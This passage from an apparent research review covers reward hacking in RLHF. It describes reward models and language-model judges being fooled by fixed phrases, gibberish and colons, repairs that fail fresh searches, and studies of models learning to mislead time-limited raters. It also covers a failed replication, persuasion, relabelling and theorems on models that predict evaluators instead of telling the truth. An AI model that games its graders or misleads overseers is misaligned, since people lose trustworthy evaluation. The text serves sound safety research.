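| Skywork, 1.5 billion weights | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion weights | 0.320 | 0.377 |
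| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The Qwen model can be exploited, even though it looks robust on the evidence above. When the researchers trained a small language model to maximize the Qwen model's score, it learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0, the top of the scale, while accuracy fell to 0%.

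The two searches probably gave different results because the Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step. Extra tokens therefore can't give a high score to a solution that still contains an error, but a language model in training can avoid errors by not doing any mathematics.

This result is the clearest support for the existence claim in any of these studies. Scores can't exceed 1.0, so a correct solution could at best tie with the empty sentence. The empty sentence also clearly fails the intended standard, because it doesn't attempt the problem.

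Training against the smaller Skywork model raised its score from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues paraphrased solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain remained after paraphrasing, even though the solutions were almost always wrong.

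### Language models as judges

Developers can also ask a general language model to compare or grade answers, without adding a layer that outputs a score. Such a judge can be easy to fool. Zhang and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which adding a short phrase, or even a single colon, could make judges give answers high scores regardless of quality. They also cite work in which changing the order of the answers or claiming that most people agreed raised scores. In a separate 2024 study, structured gibberish disrupted the judge's instructions and let a trivial program that ignored the questions get high marks.

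Three of the ten models in *reWordBench* were of this type, including two with 70 billion weights, and their accuracy fell by similar amounts to that of the others. Many of the attacks on judges were designed by hand, so a thorough automated search might find more.

Bukharin and colleagues' results suggest that language-model judges can miss failures that people notice. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-weight reward model as successes, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. One possible reason is that Llama 405B shares weaknesses with the reward model, which was built from a Llama model. For the other two targets, though, Llama 405B's verdicts roughly matched people's.

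### Repairs that passed a fixed test

KataGo learned to beat every attacker it had trained against but still lost to new ones. Testing a repaired reward model therefore requires a new search for adversarial inputs as well as the examples that exposed the original problem.

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. For a score r(x, y), where y is the answer to a prompt x and ỹ is its paraphrase, the training penalty gains the term

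$$\alpha\,\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\bigr)^2$$

where α sets how much consistency matters. On the hardest conversations in their benchmark, the average loss of accuracy fell from 16.6 percentage points to 8.7, and the improvement extended to changes that the model had not trained on. Part of this came from lower accuracy before the changes, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy after the changes rose by only 3.6 points, from 54.1% to 57.7%.

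In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used the reward model to find its own mistakes. At each word, their method looks at a language model's most likely continuations and picks the one that pushes the score furthest in the wrong direction. This produces bad answers with high scores and good answers with low scores. They added corrected examples to the training data, enlarging it by about 10%, and retrained the reward model.

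Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the repaired model with four fixed changes, including padding and misspellings. It was more robust on average, though not to capitalized words, and its ordinary accuracy fell by less than two points. Half of the method looks for good answers that the model underrates, which does little to stop an optimizer from choosing a bad one. They say the repaired model is not universally robust, and that generating every possible failure may be infeasible.

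### Repairs that faced a new search

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran new searches against every model they repaired. They took 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three worse ones. The searches edited each worse answer until it outscored the good one or the search reached its limit of 512 steps, trying up to 256 edited versions at each step. The table shows how often the searches succeeded against a reward model with 3 billion weights.

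| Training | Character and word edits | Token swaps guided by the model's slope | Swaps suggested by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Similar scores for paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Slope-guided token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| Four methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

The repair in the second row is essentially Wu and colleagues'. It had roughly halved the damage on one part of a fixed test, but here it barely lowered the success of any search.

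Combining four methods (all but the paraphrases) worked best overall. Even when a search succeeded, it often needed more steps. For character and word edits, the average number of steps rose from 98 to 276, counting each failure as 512. Tamber and colleagues warn that the same models would look much more robust if the search had a smaller budget. They also found that the repairs often protected only against attacks like the ones in training, and that no method was perfectly robust against any attack.

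The 97% in the last column may overstate the problem. Nobody checked whether the edited answers were still worse, and dozens of sensible word swaps could correct a mistake in an answer. Morris and colleagues found the same difficulty in attacks on text classifiers. It matters less for random character changes, which are unlikely to improve an answer.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the bad answers from their search to the training data as examples to reject, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Language models could also train against the retrained reward model for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse. The process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

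But this was the same kind of search each time. It relies on a second reward model to identify bad answers, so it misses any that both models overrate. The answers it found weren't very diverse, and adding more than about 1,000 of them made the results worse. The repaired model might still be vulnerable to other searches, as KataGo was. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on their gibberish as a defense but leave that to future work.

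### Limiting extreme scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute over-optimization mainly to large differences in the size of a reward model's final internal states. A larger state can produce a more extreme score. Their method adds a penalty that keeps the scores in each training batch centered on zero, which discourages unusually large ones.

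The repaired models did better on unfamiliar inputs in four tests of over-optimization. Hong and colleagues also trained language models against a repaired reward model with 8 billion weights. The answers became 40% shorter, and their win rate on a standard test rose by 7%. That training is a search, though milder than a search for the worst possible answer. The penalty has to change the order of the answers to protect against a strong optimizer, because shrinking every score by the same factor would leave the same answer first.

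A repair can also leave the reward model alone and change how much the language model learns from each score. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For each answer, the method calculates how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move before the answer fell on the other side of the average. If A is the answer's score minus the average, h its internal state and h̄ the group's average state, this distance is

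$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

Training then gives less weight to answers with a small Δ. Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, but the first answer's state differs from the average by 5 and the second's by 50. Δ is 0.5/5 = 0.1 for the first and 0.5/50 = 0.01 for the second, so the second gets less weight.

In most of their experiments, Ono and colleagues got better answers with this method than with the alternatives. However, it removes none of the reward model's adversarial inputs and may not detect the worst of them. Since A is the product of the last layer's weights and h − h̄, Δ is largest when the state has moved straight along the scoring direction. The method would therefore rate a string of gibberish that moved the state this way as especially trustworthy.

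### From some models to all models

A successful search is evidence only about the model it attacked, and a failed one proves even less, as the Qwen model shows.

Researchers could settle the existence claim for one model and prompt by scoring every possible answer, but this is practical only for very short answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion two-token answers, which would take about six months to score at a thousand per second. Three-token answers would take more than 60,000 years. Even if a search found no adversarial answers among the short ones, longer ones might exist, since some of the gibberish got its high score only after 1,792 tokens.

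The choice of models also limits the conclusions. Researchers attack the reward models they can get, which are mostly open and small compared with the models that leading developers train. The largest in these studies had 340 billion weights, and most had fewer than 30 billion. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks succeeded less often against larger models, but those models also differed in their training data and in the second model that guided the search. *HARVE* found no consistent benefit from size.

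The reward models behind leading AI systems may be harder to fool, particularly if their developers already run searches like these and train on the results. But the language models trained against them are far more capable than the small ones in these experiments, so they may be better at finding any flaws that remain.

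## 2018 to 2026: can a reward model be as hard to fool as its human raters?

No human rater would have accepted the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers. If developers could remove every failure that a rater would catch, a reward model would be as hard to fool as its raters. Whether that would be enough depends on how often the raters are wrong.

For an answer x, let r̂(x) be the reward model's score, h(x) the score its raters would give, and r(x) the score by the intended standard. The model's total error is then

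$$\hat{r}(x) - r(x) = [\hat{r}(x) - h(x)] + [h(x) - r(x)]$$

The first bracket is the imitation error and the second is the rater error.

### Errors that add and errors that cancel

The two errors added up for the flattering essay, which the raters overrated by 3 points and the model by 4. They can also cancel. Suppose a medical answer deserves a 3 out of 10 because it cites a study that doesn't exist. The raters don't check the citation and would give the answer a 6. But the model penalizes the answer's clumsy English more than the raters do, and gives it a 3. The rater error is +3, the imitation error is −3, and the score is right by accident. Retraining the model to match its raters would raise the score to 6, making it less accurate.

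A reward model that imitated its human raters perfectly would overrate every answer that fools them, so a bad answer that would get their highest score would also get the model's. An imperfect imitator may not overrate all of these answers, but it also overrates others that would fool no rater.

An optimizer looks for answers where the sum of the two errors is large. The table shows what happens to the top-scoring answer among 1,000 equally good ones as the imitation error shrinks. It assumes that the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, and that the rater error has a standard deviation of 1.

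| Standard deviation of imitation error | Expected total error of the top answer | Part from imitation error | Part from rater error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

Better imitation reduces the total error, but the same search then exploits the raters' mistakes more.

### Can a person's values be wrong?

Raters can be wrong only relative to some standard. Wei Dai argued in 2018 that human values probably have adversarial inputs too. Machine learning systems tend to fail on such inputs and on situations unlike their training data. Dai compared the brain to a collection of these systems, put together by evolution with little foresight, and saw no reason to expect it to avoid the problem. Dai had previously thought people had the equivalent of software bugs in rare cases, but by then thought they probably judge sensibly only in a small,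 hard-to-define region of possible situations, and badly in much of the space around it.

Even a well-meaning AI system could lead people out of that region. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, invent entertainment more addictive than social media, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A system trying to find out what someone most wants could in effect be searching for adversarial inputs to that person's values. Dai also expected deliberate manipulation to be easier to learn than defense, because a manipulator can check whether the target's opinion has changed, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion.

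One participant in the discussion asked how a value system could be misaligned with itself. An image classifier is wrong when it disagrees with people or with the facts, but a person's values seem to be the ground truth about what that person values. This participant expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random, and thought that an argument that changed their mind would probably do so by changing their beliefs about the facts. Another participant argued that the problem has no solution if people can never identify the situations in which their values go wrong, and that if they can, their complete values don't go wrong after all.

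Dai had no formal definition, but thought some values were more arbitrary than others. A value someone holds because a cosmic ray hit their brain seems less truly theirs than one they can defend with a deep philosophical argument. Dai also suggested that people apply their values to a mental model of a situation, and that this model can fail. For example, many ineffective charities might be adversarial inputs to the part of the brain that estimates how much an action helps others.

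The distinction between quick and considered judgment settles part of this dispute. Suppose a rater approves an answer after three minutes but would reject it after an hour with the sources. The first verdict was wrong by the rater's own standard, so the objection fails for quick judgments. The dilemma also fails, because the rater could have identified the mistake but the reward model learned from the three-minute verdict.

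The objection is stronger for considered judgment, because the person has no better verdict with which to overrule it. But reflection can lead to different verdicts depending on how it happens. Suppose the same rater approves the answer again after a week of conversation with a persuasive AI system. Few people would choose that verdict as the standard, even though it took the longest to reach. Somebody has to decide which conditions of reflection count, such as access to sources and freedom from manipulation.

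One of Dai's critics thought explicit reasoning should let people notice adversarial inputs, since it has worked well in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but noted that both can be wrong in the same direction. People may already have exploited this in cults and conspiracy theories.

### Raters with three minutes

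Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between quick and considered judgment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge a language model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to maximize a score learned from people's judgments.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer. In the other task, computing students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

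| Task and reward used in training | Raters' error rate, before | Raters' error rate, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of such arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

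The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but raters approved its outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The raters weren't trying less hard, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

The trained models invented more convincing evidence, defended wrong answers more consistently, and wrote programs that were harder to read. One such program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the resulting model's wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the misleading behavior.

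### A replication that failed

The question-answering results now look much weaker as evidence about normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that the reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The code also truncated the passages given to the model being trained, leaving about 86–88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question. A model that can't find the right answer can still learn to argue well for a guess. When they reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

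Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three experiments with a newer language model. They gave both it and the reward model the full passages, and let the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but again left out part of the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

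Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had withheld the passage deliberately because real raters with limited time can't check a long source for every answer. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. They stood by their conclusion but accepted that people might disagree about how to distinguish intended from unintended deception.

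Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the 28% of answers that were still wrong, though fewer than before, might have become more convincing. Whatever caused the original model to write misleading arguments, people with three minutes and the full passage approved as many as 70% of its wrong answers. The original study therefore still shows that optimized text can fool hurried raters, but not that well-designed training would produce such text.

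The programming result is more reliable. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that task was a fixed rule that imitated how raters test programs, not a trained network.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% increase. Misleading language also became more common. On political questions, for example, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and technically true but misleading statements by 4.1%. These figures don't measure rater error, because they don't show whether the evaluators would have lowered their ratings after closer study.

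### Persuasion in longer conversations

Having more time and being able to ask questions may not protect raters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for policy proposals in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

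The AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. A rater with only a few minutes to check a long answer also faces many claims at once, so shorter answers might help, though this experiment didn't test that.

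The study shows that AI systems can change people's judgments more than human experts can, but not that they make those judgments worse. Good information should change people's minds, and policy questions have no set of correct answers for checking whether a change was a mistake.

### One model against one rater

A reward model has some advantage over any single rater because it can learn from many people, and averaging removes the mistakes they make independently. Wen and colleagues' programming data allow a rough estimate of the benefit. The correlation was 0.63 between two raters' verdicts and 0.49 between a rater's verdict and the program's actual correctness. If each verdict combines a judgment that all the raters share with independent noise, the shared judgment has a correlation of √0.63, or about 0.79, with one rater's verdict, and of 0.49/0.79, or about 0.62, with correctness. Averaging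 would then raise the correlation with correctness from 0.49 to at most 0.62, because the raters' shared mistakes would remain.

They also report a correlation of 0.59 between the raters' verdicts and the reward for passing two simple tests. That looks almost as good as a rater, since two raters had a correlation of 0.63, but by the same calculation a perfect imitator of the raters' shared judgment would have reached 0.79.

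A reward model can also learn from judgments that would take raters too long to make for every answer. Developers could pay people to spend an hour on each training example, and the model could then apply what it learned in a fraction of a second. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models learned from people who had no time limit, and the language model trained against it still became more misleading. But that reward model couldn't see the passage, so this wasn't a fair test of the idea.

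A reward model could also give strange inputs a low score or no score. Existing models do this for random tokens but not for gibberish found by a search, so this protection has been weak.

However, an attacker can copy a reward model and test tricks on it in private. A frozen model gives the same answer the same score every time, whereas a rater may remember a trick. An attacker can also query a model far more often than they could ask a person. Tamber's team ran edit searches against reward models that could try up to 131,072 versions of one answer. A rater who spent three minutes on each version would need more than three years of full-time work.

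An attacker with the model's weights can also calculate which changes would raise the score, but this advantage may matter less than the number of queries. In Tamber's tests, the search guided by gradients did slightly worse than one guided by a language model's suggestions, and the search that found gibberish used only scores.

None of these studies ran the same search, with the same budget, against both a reward model and a person. Researchers who altered images to fool people had to search for the changes on neural networks first. An attacker could similarly use an accurate reward model to search for text answers that also fool its raters. Making a model more like its raters might therefore make the raters easier to exploit.

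### Can fresh labels keep up?

Developers can repeatedly show raters the language model's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on the new verdicts. A commenter on FAR AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued that this makes adversarial robustness much less important. If the language model learns to exploit the reward model, its strange outputs will appear in the next batch, raters will mark them down, and the retrained reward model will stop rewarding them. The reward model only needs to be right about the text that the current language model tends to write, not about every possible text.

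In this view, the main problem with a fragile reward model is that it needs more labels. The commenter thought larger models were needing fewer labels and saw no reason for this trend to reverse. Raters still had to be hard for the AI system to fool, but the commenter considered that a different problem.

Gleave, one of the essay's authors, accepted much of this for ordinary RLHF. At worst, the language model would jump from one adversarial input to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. But Gleave thought the number of extra labels needed could be far from modest. Suppose an answer can use any combination of 20 misleading tricks. A reward model that learns about each trick separately might need only about 20 corrections, but one that learns to reject only the exact combinations raters have seen could need 2^20, or about a million. At three minutes each, those would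 take about 52,000 hours. Deliberate adversarial training had left models vulnerable, and Gleave saw no reason why the accidental adversarial training in RLHF should do better.

They also disagreed about the harm done before a failure is corrected. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behavior for a period could create a part of the system that works against its developers, and that later training might teach this part to hide instead of removing it. The commenter expected such failures to be harmless and to appear early, which would give companies a commercial reason to fix them. Gleave suggested returning the language model to an earlier saved version whenever raters found an exploit, so that the final model would never have been rewarded for it. The extra resources this required would indicate how much fragility matters.

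Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of relabelling. Their reward models had 70 million or 160 million weights, and a reward model with 7 billion weights replaced the human raters. Exploitation decreased over the rounds as the small reward models came closer to the large one. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth in every version they tried. Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds helped a great deal.

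These results support the commenter's claim that relabelling repairs much of the damage, but the repair was incomplete even in this small experiment. They also fit Gleave's proposal, since starting each round from the original language model was reliable, while methods that continued from later versions often failed to recover from early exploitation. That could just mean that exploitative behaviour is hard to train away, and doesn't show that any part of the model was hiding.

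The experiment measures only imitation error, because the large reward model was both the rater and the standard. With human raters, relabelling can't correct an answer that fools them, since they would approve it again. Gleave raised this problem with tasks too complex for people to judge, where nobody can supply the correction. He suggested that a model might be trained to answer "I don't know" in such cases, and that other AI systems could then help people work out the answer. But he thought detecting adversarial inputs was itself a hard problem.

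### Mistakes that training can learn

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about evaluators who know less than the system they evaluate. In the paper's setup, an AI system answers questions about the world, and an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. The system is honest if it always gives the answer it considers most likely to be true, and an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer the evaluator will believe.

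The first theorem concerns learnable mistakes. Let Y be the true answer, E the evaluator's verdict and o everything the system observes. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, somewhere in training,

$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid o) \ne \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid o)$$

An evaluator's mistakes are learnable when its most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose that programs of a certain kind have a bug 80% of the time, but the evaluator declares 90% of them correct. Answering "correct" then earns the reward 90% of the time, and answering "buggy" only 10%. A system is "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every change of conditions. By the theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator.

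Random mistakes don't have this effect if they are rare enough. Suppose the evaluator misjudges a random 20% of programs. A program with an 80% chance of having a bug then gets the verdict "buggy" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, so the honest answer still earns the highest expected reward.

The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. A system that tells the truth and a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict then earn the same reward throughout training. If the training method favors neither, it may produce either one. The two systems behave differently only later, for example when a program contains a bug too subtle for the evaluator to find.

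The first theorem covers almost all situations with a single decision and a single reward, provided that the best way to answer depends on circumstances and the answer can affect the reward only directly, not by changing anything else the reward depends on. The framework also assumes that developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, that questions ask only for the value of one variable, and that the system isn't mistaken about what it observes. It further assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and lacks only information, which Friedl and colleagues call too optimistic.

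No real system is optimal under every change of conditions, so the first theorem describes a limit that training may approach. The second theorem shows a risk but doesn't give its probability. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, such as simpler ones, but nobody knows whether telling the truth is simpler for a network than predicting what people will believe.

The theorems are about systems that answer questions, but a reward model can be treated as one whose answer is a score. The first theorem then matches the effect of averaging raters' errors, which removes random mistakes but leaves predictable ones for the model to learn. The second leaves open the possibility that the model is harder to fool than its raters. If they label only cases they can judge correctly, the model might learn the intended standard and apply it where they would fail, though correct labels alone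 can't guarantee this.

The impossibility result covers training that depends only on a system's behavior, so Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on its internal workings. In an early attempt at detection, Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to look for incorrect programs written by a model that had learned to mislead raters. The probe did little better than guessing, although a similar one had separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly in earlier research on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.
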